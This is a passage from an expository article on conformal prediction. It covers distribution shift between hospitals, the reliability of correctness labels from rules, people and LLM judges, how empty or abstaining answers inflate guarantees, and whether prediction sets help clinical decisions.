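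The 20% figure concerns a limit on the error rate, so it shouldn't be quoted as a failure rate for conformal prediction sets. The same system has a conformal threshold for rejecting unfamiliar cells, and clustering harmed that threshold much less. With a 95% target, the threshold accepted between 93.2% and 96.5% of ordinary cells in 95% of the re-splits.

For a prediction set, one valid remedy is to draw a single image at random from each calibration patient. The theorem then applies to a randomly chosen image from a new patient. However, a 95% target then needs at least 19 patients instead of 19 images, and keeping coverage within five points of a 90% target takes 128 patients instead of 128 cases. Few studies report their calibration data by patient. Olsson's 837 calibration biopsies came from 123 men, and the calibration images in the white blood cell study came from about six patients.

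### Recalibrate on local cases

A hospital that suspects a mismatch can respond in three ways, each with its own requirements:

| Response | What the hospital needs | What it still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | Recent local cases with confirmed diagnoses | Later patients resemble these cases |
| Reweight the old calibration cases | A model of what has changed | Nothing outside that model has changed |
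| Monitor coverage | Confirmed diagnoses soon after each prediction | Staff notice a failure before it does much harm |

Recalibration is the most dependable option, and it doesn't require retraining. *Calibration of MRI-based reference intervals to new samples* (2026) explains that only the calibration cases and the new case have to be exchangeable, so the model can be trained on data from any source.

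When Mehrtens and colleagues recalibrated on 1,000 images from the two unfamiliar clinics, coverage returned to its target. But they cut the images from a small number of slides, so calibration and test images probably came from the same patients, which weakens this evidence. They warn that repeating the recalibration at every site could be very burdensome.

Recalibration restores coverage but doesn't improve the model, so the prediction sets may become too large to be useful. *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* (2026) tested this on eye scans from other sites, using 10% of each site's cases for calibration. At one site, recalibration raised a model's coverage from 92% to 95%, and the share of scans given a single diagnosis fell from 95% to 91%. At another, the same model's coverage rose from 75% to 95%, but the share fell from 95%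 to 21%.

The pancreatic study had a similar result. Yasar and colleagues recalibrated on 37 tumours from the new group and averaged the results over 20 random splits. Coverage was 98.4% at the 95% target, but the system gave no single answer for 61% of tumours. Splitting the new group at random nearly ensures good coverage, so the 61% is more informative than the coverage figure. At an 80% target, the system covered 89% of tumours and gave no single answer for only 6.5%. A hospital would have to decide whether an 80% guarantee is worth having for a label that may influence chemotherapy.

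### Weight for a known change

If a hospital knows only how the mix of patients has changed, it can give more weight to calibration patients who resemble its own. Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, tested this on pairs of US hospitals. They estimated the weights from patients' records without using outcomes from the new hospital.

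Ordinary calibration fell short of the 90% coverage target in 63% of tests for predicting death, 78% for identifying medical conditions and 60% for predicting the remaining length of stay. Weighting reduced these shares to 5%, 27% and 10%. This is a real improvement, but even a sound method falls slightly short in nearly half of all calibrations, so a rate of 60% isn't as bad as it sounds. A rate of 5% suggests that the weighted method's coverage is usually above the 90% target.

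The larger sets support the same conclusion. For predicting death, the average set grew from 1.31 to 1.64 of the two possible outcomes, so at least 64% of patients got a set containing both "dies" and "survives". For length of stay, the average range grew from about 8 days to 34. A likely reason is that a simple classifier could usually identify which hospital a patient came from. Few patients at the old hospital then resemble those at the new one, and the weighted calibration depends mostly on those few.

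Weighting for a change in inputs corrects only that change. Tuwani and Beam acknowledge that their method may fail if the outcome becomes more common or if similar patients begin to fare differently. The same limitation may explain why weighting had no effect for the pancreatic tumours. A classifier could barely distinguish the two groups by the genes that define the subtypes, so there was little difference in inputs to correct. Any remaining mismatch would lie in how gene activity relates to the labels. The study labelled each tumour by comparing it with the others in its own group, so the same tumour could have received a different label in the other group.

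Weighting also requires the calibration set to include cases similar to the new ones. The review of brain imaging suggests that weights can "neutralize continuous scanner drift". They might, but if every calibration scan comes from a weak magnet and every new scan from a much stronger one, there may be no similar scans to give more weight to.

A change in prevalence is simpler to handle. Mehrtens and colleagues suggest that a hospital take the frequency of each diagnosis from its past records and weight the calibration set to match. This works if the distribution of scores within each diagnosis stays the same.

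### Monitor coverage over time

A hospital can also keep the old threshold and count how often the sets are right. Olsson and colleagues present this as a major benefit of conformal prediction. The differences were large, so their statistical test needed only 49 biopsies to detect the change of scanner, and 10 and 12 to detect the two outside laboratories.

Smaller drops in coverage take longer to detect. Suppose a hospital has a 90% coverage target and checks every 100 confirmed diagnoses, raising an alarm if 16 or more prediction sets missed the diagnosis. If true coverage is 90%, a false alarm occurs about 4% of the time. The check detects a fall to 80% coverage 87% of the time, but a fall to 85% only 43% of the time. A clinic that confirms 20 diagnoses a month needs five months for a single check. The count can also mislead if doctors order the confirming test mainly for patients they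 are already worried about.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme drop in coverage. Models for predicting kidney disease had 97% coverage on their validation data but only 22% to 25% on intensive care patients, against a 90% target. The paper calls such a collapse "an immediate signal" to the operator, but the operator can notice it immediately only if they already know which patients have kidney disease.

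Without diagnoses, a hospital can still watch the size of the sets. A sudden rise in large sets is a useful warning, but small sets don't show that the predictions are reliable. In network security, *The dashboard says "perfect"* (2026) reports that the share of cases without exactly one answer rose sharply in all twelve trials on data from another year. But in the kidney study, two of the models gave a single answer for at least 99% of the intensive care patients, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong.

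A hospital group should also check each site separately. If coverage is 85% at one hospital and 95% at another of the same size, the combined figure is 90%. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of cancellation matters in practice. The researchers predicted deaths in intensive care at 82 hospitals and set separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement on record. In the combined data, the separate thresholds brought coverage in the worse-covered group closer to the target. When the researchers assessed each hospital separately, the gain shrank for all three models and became a loss for one.

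*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts its threshold after each outcome, on business records from before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. With a fixed threshold, coverage was close to the 90% target on the earlier data but ranged from 12% to 100% on the later data. The adaptive method restored average coverage but made the prediction sets much less informative. In a hospital, it also depends on outcomes arriving quickly.

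### Can conformal prediction "overcome" a shift?

Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, write that conformal prediction "can overcome domain shifts" caused by differences in how laboratories collect data or in how common a condition is. They qualify this in the next sentence, writing that the method keeps its guarantee when coupled with "larger or new representative calibration datasets".

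With new representative data, the claim is true but uninformative, because the hospital has replaced the mismatched calibration set with a matching one and the ordinary theorem applies again. The word "larger" is a mistake unless the extra cases come from the new population. Ten thousand cases from a hospital with different patients give a precise threshold only for that hospital's patients.

Papangelou and colleagues also tested a lymphoma classifier on 789 samples from a second dataset. Coverage was 96.6% at a 95% target, although 38% of the prediction sets contained more than one subtype. They write that they "proved" the classifier could generalise to different distributions. A statistical test had confirmed that the two datasets differed, but both used the same kind of preserved tissue and the same model of gene chip. The result is encouraging for similar laboratories, but one successful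 transfer can't prove that the classifier generalises more widely.

*Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) makes a subtler version of the claim when it says that exchangeability "permits certain forms of distributional shift". Exchangeability is weaker than independence because it allows cases to depend on one another. But it still requires every case, old or new, to follow the same distribution, so it doesn't allow the population to change after calibration.

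Every method has to assume something about how later patients differ from those in the calibration data. The limit that Shihab and Afrin proved for LLM judges also applies to hospitals. If a shadow that meant a scar at the old hospital usually means a tumour at the new one, the new hospital can't detect this from scans without diagnoses. It can detect it from confirmed local diagnoses, but it still has to assume that its next patients will be similar.

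## Check who or what decided that an answer was correct

A conformal guarantee bounds agreement with the person or system that supplied the correctness labels for calibration, such as a radiologist or a chatbot, even if some of those labels are wrong.

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) states clearly that its guarantees cover agreement between people and a language model, and warns that they are not "absolute correctness certificates". When a paper says only "correct" or "factual", the reader has to check the experimental section to find out who or what decided.

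### Rules that compare an answer with a reference

The cheapest labels come from a fixed rule that compares the model's answer with one written by a person. In 2024, Quach and colleagues used a different rule for each of their three tasks:

| Task | An answer was acceptable if |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions | it exactly matched a reference answer, ignoring articles, capitals and punctuation |
| News summaries | its word overlap with human summaries, measured by ROUGE-L, was at least 0.35 |
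| Chest X-ray reports | CheXbert, an automatic labeller, gave it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report |

Exact matching can reject correct answers. If the reference answer is "Golding" and the dataset lists no alternatives, "William Golding" counts as wrong. Such mistakes make the prediction sets larger but don't invalidate the guarantee, because if a rule accepts only correct answers, the true success rate is at least as high as the measured one.

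Word overlap can also lead to a wrong answer being accepted. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order and converts its length into a score between 0 and 1. Quach and colleagues also used it to label single sentences in X-ray reports, with a cut-off of 0.4. Suppose the radiologist wrote "There is no evidence of pneumonia" and the model wrote "There is evidence of pneumonia". The score is 0.91, so the model's sentence counts as correct even though it reverses the finding.

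CheXbert marks each of 14 conditions as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned, but doesn't record which lung is affected. In one case, the radiologist described probable scarring at the top of both lungs and the base of the left one. The generated report mentioned scarring only at the top of the right lung, but still counted as acceptable. CheXbert also labels both reports, so a finding it misses in both can't count against the generated report.

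An entailment model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, is more likely to catch the reversed pneumonia sentence. Quach and colleagues suggest entailment as a possible rule for labelling sentences, but in their experiments they used an entailment model only to score sentences in news summaries, and labelled them by word overlap. It is sensible to score and label with different methods, because if one model did both, any false sentence that fooled it would get a good score and the label "correct".

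### Human labels

Mohri and Hashimoto examined crowd workers' labels from earlier studies of factuality and found "extensive errors". They therefore labelled the claims in their 150 GPT-4 answers themselves, checking facts with Google, before running their experiments. They counted factual and subjective claims as supported, and unverifiable and false claims as errors. An answer that passes their filter can therefore contain opinions, but being strict about unverifiable claims makes the guarantee more meaningful.

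Careful labelling is expensive. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators checked 1,913 claims from language models' answers at about $7.50 per claim, or roughly $14,000 in total. Two more annotators relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. But the two new annotators worked from the passage behind the original judgment, so the 94% measures agreement about what a passage supports, not whether the first annotators had found the right passage.

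### LLM judges

LLM judges are much cheaper than human judges, and they often seem to agree closely with people. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, automated labels matched the human consensus on 271 of 300 claims, or 90.3%.

A judge can agree with the truth on most answers and still accept many of the wrong ones, which are the mistakes that matter most for a guarantee. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are true, and a judge accepts all 80 along with a third of the 20 false ones. The judge is still correct on roughly 93 of the 100 claims.

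*Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) calibrates a system that combines several language models. On one benchmark, GPT-4o labelled the claims. The researchers audited these labels with a second judge, GPT-5.1, and compared that judge with human labels on 200 claims. They reviewed the 37 disagreements and found that the human label was wrong in seven. They conclude that the guarantee depends on labels that miss about one unsupported claim in three, and that the true rate of factual answers may be lower than reported.

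A team can also test a judge by applying conformal prediction to it, with human scores as the labels. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) did this for four judges that rated summaries on four criteria. All 16 combinations of judge and criterion reached 90% coverage. But for fluency and consistency, the prediction sets contained an average of 4.5 to 5 of the five possible scores, so the judges' ratings barely narrowed down the score a person would give. Those ratings would therefore be poor labels for the two criteria.

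Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, used an LLM judge for one task and physicians' labels for another to decide whether extractions were correct. Their system uses language models to extract items such as drug names, side effects and X-ray findings from medical documents. It accepts an extraction if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold and sends the rest to a person. The stated guarantee limits the false discovery rate, so that on average at most a share α of the accepted extractions is wrong.

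The first task used the official prescribing information for 1,000 drugs. GPT-4.1 extracted the items, and GPT-5-mini graded each one against the source text from 0 to 3. Only a 3 counted as correct. The second task used 100 chest X-ray reports that physicians had annotated, and an extraction counted as correct only if it matched a physician's annotation exactly in wording and category.

The abstract reports "97.7% accuracy over 128,906 entities" for the drug documents, without mentioning that a language model, GPT-5-mini, judged which extractions were correct. The methods section calls the model's labels "a high-quality ground truth". The limitations section more cautiously says that relying on GPT-5-mini "may introduce systematic biases in the ground truth". The abstract could have said, just as briefly, that 97.7% of extractions passed a check by GPT-5-mini.

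The results with physicians' labels are worse. At a tolerated error rate of 10%, the accepted extractions were right 87.6% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 87.0% for Llama-4-Maverick, although Shrestha and Kim guarantee at least 90% in a table caption. One split can fall short by chance, but the procedure is also flawed because it picks the most permissive threshold with an error rate of at most 10% on the calibration half, without correcting for the finite sample. The uncorrected rule in SCOPE's comparison also exceeded its target error rate. The stated guarantee therefore doesn't follow from Shrestha and Kim's procedure, even if every label is right.

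None of this shows that GPT-5-mini was lenient. X-ray reports are harder to read than prescribing information, and exact matching is strict. GPT-5-mini also gave less than full marks to about a quarter of the extractions about use in children. But readers can't tell from the 97.7% alone how many errors it missed.

### How much of the guarantee survives a faulty judge

Everything that a judge calls correct is either truly correct or wrong:

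P(judged correct) = P(judged correct and truly correct) + P(judged correct but wrong).

The first term on the right can't exceed P(truly correct), so

P(truly correct) ≥ P(judged correct) − P(judged correct but wrong).

Suppose a system has a 90% target and the judge labels 90% of its outputs correct, but 8% of those are wrong. Then 0.90 × 8% = 7.2% of all outputs are wrong but labeled correct, so only 82.8% are both correct and labeled correct. The true rate of correct outputs may be higher, because the judge may have rejected some good ones, but 82.8% is the most that can be guaranteed from these figures.

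GPT-5-mini found errors in 2.3% of the extractions from Shrestha and Kim's drug documents, so at a tolerated error rate of 5% a single threshold for all documents accepts practically everything. By the same reasoning as above, their result holds if GPT-5-mini wrongly passed no more than another 2.7% of the extractions, which would keep the true error rate within 5%. People could test this by checking a random sample of the extractions it passed. If they found no errors in 300, the 95% upper limit on the share wrongly passed would be about 1%.

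In claim filtering, the judge's mistakes add up across the claims in an answer. If each answer that the judge passes contains ten claims, and each claim independently has a 1% chance of being false, about 9.6% of the passed answers contain a false claim, so a 90% guarantee falls to 81.4%.

An ordinary test won't reveal the gap if the same judge labels the calibration and test examples. The judge makes the same kinds of mistakes in both, so the measured rate comes out close to 90%, as the theorem predicts. In the 82.8% example, a paper with 1,000 test outputs would report 900 correct answers when there might be only 828. Repeating the split would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure. If the judge marked every answer correct, the measured success rate would be 100% without any filtering.

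Finding the gap requires relabeling part of the test set with a more reliable method. A second language model is a weaker check than a careful person because two models may make the same factual error.

### Random mistakes and one-sided mistakes

Defenders of automatic labels can reply that bad labels often make a system more cautious. Badshah and colleagues tested this by flipping up to 20% of SCOPE's calibration labels at random while leaving the test labels clean. The average error rate stayed at or below the 10% target for all four judges on all three benchmarks, and it fell as they flipped more labels.

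Simple arithmetic explains most of this result. If a share e of the accepted verdicts is wrong and a share f of the labels is flipped at random, the error rate appears to be

e(1 − f) + (1 − e)f.

With 5% of labels flipped, an apparent error rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of about 5.6%. The measured rates were between 4.6% and 5.6%. With 10% flipped, even flawless verdicts appear wrong 10% of the time, so the method can accept very little.

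With 20% flipped, no judge gave a verdict on more than 0.4% of comparisons on average. Badshah and colleagues call this the desirable way to fail. It is better than making errors unnoticed, but it leaves the judge almost useless.

Other experiments with random labeling mistakes had similar results. *IntroConformal* (2026) filters claims made by language models that can also read images. Flipping up to 15% of its calibration labels raised the abstention rate from 25% to 77%, but the error rate stayed within the limit.

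Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, used photographs that had each been labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated on one person's labels, which differed from the majority vote for about 5% of the images. Coverage of the majority vote rose from 90% to about 93%, because the mistaken labels had high scores and pushed the threshold up. They conclude that users "should feel safe" calibrating on noisy labels in general.

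An LLM judge's mistakes may not be random, however. Suppose a judge never rejects a good output but passes a third of the bad ones, roughly the miss rate in *Calibration Is Not Verification*. If this judge finds errors in 10% of outputs, the true error rate is 15%. Only 5% of the labels are wrong, the same share as in SCOPE's mildest test. If 5% of the labels were flipped at random instead, the same measured rate of 10% would correspond to a true error rate of about 5.6%.

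An LLM judge's mistakes are likely to be one-sided. Badshah and colleagues cite evidence that LLM judges favour longer answers and text in their own style. A fluent but false answer may get a high confidence score from the model that wrote it, and the judge may mark it correct. The judge's misses would then be concentrated among the outputs that the filter keeps. *IntroConformal* acknowledges that systematic bias in the labels could make the threshold too permissive.

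Einbinder and colleagues also simulated data with ten classes and relabelled cases from the rarest classes as the most common one until 5% of the labels were wrong, which lowered coverage. They write that this pattern of errors "is not uncommon in medical applications", where an annotator may mark a rare abnormal case as normal. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's original title, or with their view that users need to correct for noise only in pathological cases. A later version has the more neutral title *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*.

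### Corrections that use a small human-labelled sample

The simplest correction is to raise the target. If at most 5% of labels are wrong, calibrating at 95% guarantees a true rate of at least 90%, regardless of the direction of the errors. Einbinder and colleagues give a version of this rule, but the formula printed in their 2022 paper adds the allowance for wrong labels to α instead of subtracting it. They concede that the rule may not be very useful, because the share of wrong labels is hard to estimate.

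Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, estimate it with a small sample that both people and the judge have labelled. Their aim is to test whether a system's failure rate is below a limit α. The sample gives the share t of bad outputs that the judge flags, and the share f of good outputs that it flags by mistake. If a system failed exactly at the limit, the judge would flag a share

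f + (t − f)α

of its outputs. With a 10% limit and a judge that flags 80% of bad outputs and 5% of good ones, this comes to 12.5%.

To pass, a system needs a flagged share clearly below 12.5%, because t and f are only estimates. Suppose the judge labels 10,000 outputs and people label 100, of which ten are bad. If a 5% chance of passing an unsafe system is acceptable, the formula gives a cut-off of about 8.5%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 4.6%. A system with a true failure rate of 7% would therefore usually not pass, even though it meets the 10% limit. Almost all of this margin is due to the small human sample, so more labels from the judge would hardly reduce it. The margin also relies on a normal approximation, which is rough when the sample contains only ten bad outputs.

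Feng and colleagues assume that both sets of outputs are independent draws from the same population. The judge's error rates must also be the same in both. Error rates measured on unfiltered answers may not hold for filtered ones, because the filter may have removed the errors that are easiest to spot.

Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, choose a threshold without estimating t and f separately. At each candidate threshold, they estimate the error rate as

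judge's rate on the large set + (human rate − judge's rate on the small set).

Suppose the judge finds errors in 6% of 10,000 outputs. On another 200 outputs, people find errors in 10% and the judge in 7%. Adding this gap of 3 percentage points to the 6% gives a corrected estimate of 9%. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the judge is bad, but a bad judge makes it noisier. The method accepts a threshold only if an upper confidence limit on the error rate is below the target. Simply pooling the judge's labels with the human ones can break the guarantee.

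The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. If they disagree on 10 of the 200 outputs, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the human labels alone. That gain is useful, but the estimate is still much less precise than one from 10,000 human labels. The method also assumes that the human-labelled outputs, the judge-labelled outputs and future outputs are independent draws from one population. Einbinder and colleagues tested it on image classification and on deciding when a language model can stop reading a text early, so its value for factuality labels is uncertain.

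*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) uses labelled examples to learn how far to trust each judge in a panel. In Li's idealised model, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the system can reverse the less accurate judge's vote. This requires the judge's bias to be stable. The model also assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent once the right answer is known, which is doubtful for judges built on similar language models. In experiments on four benchmarks, calibrated full panels usually gave better probabilities than small panels of the most accurate judges, even after Li removed duplicate judges from the same model family.

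*Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a correction that removes the effect of label noise if the mistakes are uniformly random and their rate is known. These assumptions are easy to overlook, and a team using an LLM judge can't take either for granted.

*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) uses a small labelled sample to choose which automatic labels to keep, so that on average only a limited share of those kept is wrong. The method assumes that cases are drawn independently from one population. The labels it keeps will tend to come from easier cases, so a team that calibrated only on those cases would set its threshold on a sample unlike the cases it will later handle.

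All these corrections treat the human labels as correct, and the labeled sample has to come from the deployed system's outputs. At $7.50 per claim, checking 200 answers with ten claims each would cost $15,000, and the check may need to be repeated after every change of judge or model.

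## Check what the certified event leaves out

Even when a conformal guarantee holds exactly, with matching data and careful labels, users may learn little from it about what they want to know. The theorem covers only one event, and a system can make that event happen often by giving empty answers, declining hard cases or listing extra diagnoses.

### Empty answers count as correct

Claim filtering counts an empty answer as fully factual because it contains no false claims. Suppose a filter with a 90% target processes 100 answers. It empties 40, leaves 50 with only true claims, and leaves 10 with at least one false claim. Measured factuality is 90%, which meets the target. But only 60 of the answers users see still contain any claims, and 50 of those 60, or 83%, are free of false ones.

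Yi Chen and colleagues, in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose two measures that reveal this. The non-empty rate is the share of answers that keep at least one claim, which is 60% in the example. Non-vacuous factuality is the share of non-empty answers without a false claim, here 83%. Ordinary factuality combines the two:

factuality = (1 − non-empty rate) + non-empty rate × non-vacuous factuality.

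When empty answers count as factual, a reader can work out how often the visible answers are right from the factuality and the share of empty answers. At 90% factuality, half of the visible answers contain a false claim if 80% of answers are empty, and all of them do if 90% are empty.

When the model's original answer contained nothing true, an empty answer is the best result the filter could produce. But Chen and colleagues gave the model reference material that was supposed to be enough to answer the question, so they treat an empty answer as a sign that the system as a whole has failed.

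The name "non-vacuous factuality" is slightly too strong, because the measure excludes only answers with no claims. Suppose someone asks when the Berlin Wall fell, and the filter keeps only the claim that the wall divided a German city. This response is non-empty and factual, but it doesn't answer the question.

Chen and colleagues define sufficient correctness as the share of answers with enough correct information to recover the right answer. A low value could mean that the model left out the key fact or that the filter deleted it. To separate these causes, they also compute the measure using only the questions whose unfiltered answer was sufficient. If 80 of 100 answers were sufficient before filtering and 36 of those still are afterwards, this conditional measure is 36/80, or 45%, and the filter made the other 55% insufficient. GPT-5-nano judges sufficiency for both measures, so they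 share the weaknesses of other labels from a language model.

In the experiments, usefulness was low when the factuality target was high. On short biographies, every scorer tested kept few true claims at the higher targets. On competition mathematics, when the scorer could see the reference material, the filter kept more true claims and, at high targets, left fewer answers empty.

At a 95% target, scoring claims with Qwen3-0.6B preserved useful answers about as well as scoring them with Qwen3-32B, which has roughly fifty times as many parameters. Small entailment models matched or beat language models that rated the claims. A team whose filter removes every claim from too many answers should therefore try a different kind of scorer before a larger one.

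### Wrong answers per patient and wrong answers per answer

Any system that abstains, such as the lung cancer system TRUECAM, has two error rates: the share of all cases it answers wrongly and the share of its answers that are wrong. The two rates differ more as the system abstains more. The table shows how many wrong answers a 5% limit on each rate allows in 1,000 cases.

| Cases answered | Wrong answers allowed if the limit covers all cases | Share of answers that can be wrong | Wrong answers allowed if the limit covers answered cases |
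|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 50 |
| 500 | 50 | 10% | 25 |
| 200 | 50 | 25% | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 5 |

A phrase such as "a 5% error rate with abstention" could mean either that at most 5% of all patients receive a wrong diagnosis from the system or that at most 5% of the diagnoses it gives are wrong. The first limit is over all cases, while the second is over only the cases the system answers.

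A hospital manager who wants to know how many patients an automated system will harm can use the limit over all cases, but a doctor looking at one of the system's answers needs the limit over answered cases. Dong and Shinnou set out to guarantee the second kind of limit.

A guarantee about the share of answers that are wrong needs more data, because only the calibration cases that the system answers count as evidence. Suppose a team wants 95% confidence that at most 5% of answers are wrong, and has fixed a single threshold in advance. Even if every answer is right, the team needs at least 59 answered calibration cases with the exact binomial bound (Clopper–Pearson), or 600 with the simpler Hoeffding bound. Dong and Shinnou allow either bound. If the system answers one case in five, the team needs about 295 labelled cases for the first bound and 3,000 for the second.

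Neither limit covers the cases that the system passes on. Suppose half of a clinic's cases are easy and half are hard, and its doctors misdiagnose 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, for an average of 10%. The clinic installs a system that answers the easy half, is wrong 5% of the time and refers the rest. The system meets its 5% limit exactly, but the clinic's overall error rate is now

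0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 18% = 11.5%.

The clinic has become less accurate even though the system's guarantee is true. The numbers are invented, but the problem can arise wherever people already do better on the easy cases than the limit requires. Detecting it requires measuring how well people handle both easy and hard cases. TrustGate's coverage-or-abstain theorem has the same gap, because a flagged question counts as a success whatever happens to it next.

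### The right diagnosis among implausible ones

A prediction set can also meet its target by including the right label alongside others that no expert would consider. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with Pap smears, which doctors use to screen for cervical cancer.

The smears came from a hospital in rural Kenya. The researchers cut small images, called tiles, from the digitised slides and sorted them into four classes: normal, low-grade lesion, high-grade lesion and artefact. They trained three neural networks and applied three conformal methods to each. For the test, four experts each labelled all 438 tiles from 25 slides, giving each tile one label.

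Hagos and colleagues then compared the prediction sets with the experts' labels in two ways. They measured coverage against the label that most experts chose, and agreement against every label that at least one expert chose. If three experts say "normal" and one says "low-grade", a set with only "normal" covers the majority label but omits "low-grade", so it doesn't fully reflect the experts' disagreement.

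They scored agreement by precision, the share of the set's labels that some expert also chose, and recall, the share of the experts' labels that the set included. These are the results for one of the networks, ResNet-18, at a 95% target:

| Method | Coverage of the majority label | Labels per set | Precision | Recall | Same labels as the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 92% | 1.69 | 80% | 70% | 34% |
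| APS | 96% | 2.08 | 72% | 76% | 29% |
| RAPS | 98% | 2.21 | 69% | 78% | 27% |

LAC uses the score from the earlier worked example, one minus the model's probability. APS adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the correct one, and RAPS adds a penalty to that sum, meant to discourage large sets.

Across all nine combinations of network and method, coverage at the 95% target ranged from 89% to 98%. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.66 to 0.70. Hagos and colleagues conclude that coverage overestimates performance, and warn that doctors may take every label in a set seriously because the correct one is there.

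Coverage and F1 measure different things, so a lower F1 doesn't mean the coverage figure is too high. If all four experts label a tile "normal" and the prediction set contains "normal" and "low-grade", precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 0.67. One extra label on an easy tile can therefore produce a score close to the study's average.

The experts' labels are also an incomplete list of what is plausible. If one expert in ten would call a tile low-grade, the chance that none of four does so is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With more experts, some labels that count as mistakes here might have been on the list. Agreement among the experts was only fair, with a kappa of 0.32 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is complete agreement).

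With APS, the prediction sets contained the majority label 96% of the time but included, on average, only 76% of the labels that experts had given. A doctor who used such a set to rule out the missing labels would sometimes rule out a diagnosis that another expert had given.

The researchers found that APS with ResNet-18 returned as many labels as the experts had used on 93% of tiles, but the same labels on only 29%. For this combination, a longer set was a useful sign that a tile was ambiguous, though it often didn't include the right alternatives. With other combinations, the number of labels matched less often, on as few as 58% of tiles.

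Hagos and colleagues also tested the system on bone marrow cells, for which none of the four labels could be right. Only one of the three networks produced larger sets. The coverage guarantee assumes that the correct answer is among the options, so a small set doesn't show that it is.

The tables report coverage overall and by set size, but a screening programme would also want coverage for high-grade lesions alone. These made up 52 of the 1,441 calibration tiles, or 3.6%. At a 95% target, a group that small could go entirely uncovered without breaking the guarantee. This probably didn't happen, because the networks ranked high-grade tiles well, but the overall coverage figure can't rule it out.

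### Does coverage help anyone decide?

A doctor's best choice of action depends on how likely each diagnosis is for the patient and how much harm each mistake would do, and coverage measures neither.

Suppose a patient has a headache, and the model gives tension headache a probability of 0.60, migraine 0.36 and brain haemorrhage 0.04. In the ten-question example from the start, the threshold was 0.71 for an 80% target and 0.93 for a 90% target. Haemorrhage has a score of 0.96, above both thresholds, so both sets leave it out. Suppose also that sending a patient home with a haemorrhage does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary scan. If the 4% is reliable, sending the patient home has an expected harm of 0.04 × 100 = 4 units, compared with at most 1 for the scan, so the doctor should order the scan even though both sets exclude haemorrhage.

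Here a calibrated probability would be more useful than the set. A model is calibrated if about 4% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 4% have the condition, and likewise for other probabilities. Doctors and patients can combine this probability with their own view of the harms, whereas a set applies one cut-off to everybody. But many neural networks give badly calibrated probabilities, which is a common reason for using conformal prediction. If the model gave 4% but the true figure were 0.4%, the scan would not be worthwhile.

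Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, develop a theory that connects prediction sets to the choices of risk-averse decision makers. A simple cautious rule, known as max–min, is to choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. Under this rule, a doctor orders the scan if the set contains haemorrhage and sends the patient home if it contains only migraine and tension headache.

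This rule ignores every diagnosis outside the set. At a 95% target, the set can miss the true diagnosis for one patient in twenty. If each of those patients had a haemorrhage and went home, the average harm would be 5 units per patient, compared with 1 unit if everyone were scanned. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) therefore proposes a rule that also weighs losses outside the set. In the paper's experiments, the new rule consistently reduced worst-case risk and critical mistakes compared with max–min, and it helped most where the excluded cases could be catastrophic. Unlike the coverage theorem, the new rule requires someone to specify how bad each outcome is.

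The action can also change the outcome. A prediction that a patient will deteriorate may lead to treatment that prevents the deterioration. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, point out that nobody can then specify the uncertainty separately from the rule for choosing an action. They say more generally that a statistically valid set doesn't by itself determine what to do.

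### Ben Recht's criticism and Jessica Hullman's reply

In 2024 the computer scientist Ben Recht questioned whether prediction sets with average guarantees help much with decisions. Hullman summarised Recht's objections and replied to them in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*

Recht argues that decision makers want a guarantee for the case in front of them, which conformal prediction can't give without further assumptions. Acting on a prediction can also change the distribution and so break exchangeability. Recht also complains that researchers care about the guarantee whether or not the sets are useful, since the theorem gives 95% coverage even with two data points. With so few calibration cases, the set contains every option.

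If a doctor can change the treatment when it fails, Recht writes, "it almost doesn't matter if your prediction bands were correct". Recht argues that with this kind of recourse, a single best guess followed by corrections would be nearly optimal.

This depends on the mistake showing up in time and being easy to undo. A doctor can often switch a patient from one skin cream to another, but can't undo the delay in treating a melanoma. One reader of Hullman's post similarly said that a wrong diagnosis usually leaves the patient with worse choices than before. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who runs the blog where the post appeared, added that Recht's argument suits a stream of low-stakes decisions better than one big decision. Gelman's example is a forecast that a candidate will get 49% of the vote, give or take 3 points. Someone who keeps only the best guess will predict a loss and leave out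 that the race is close.

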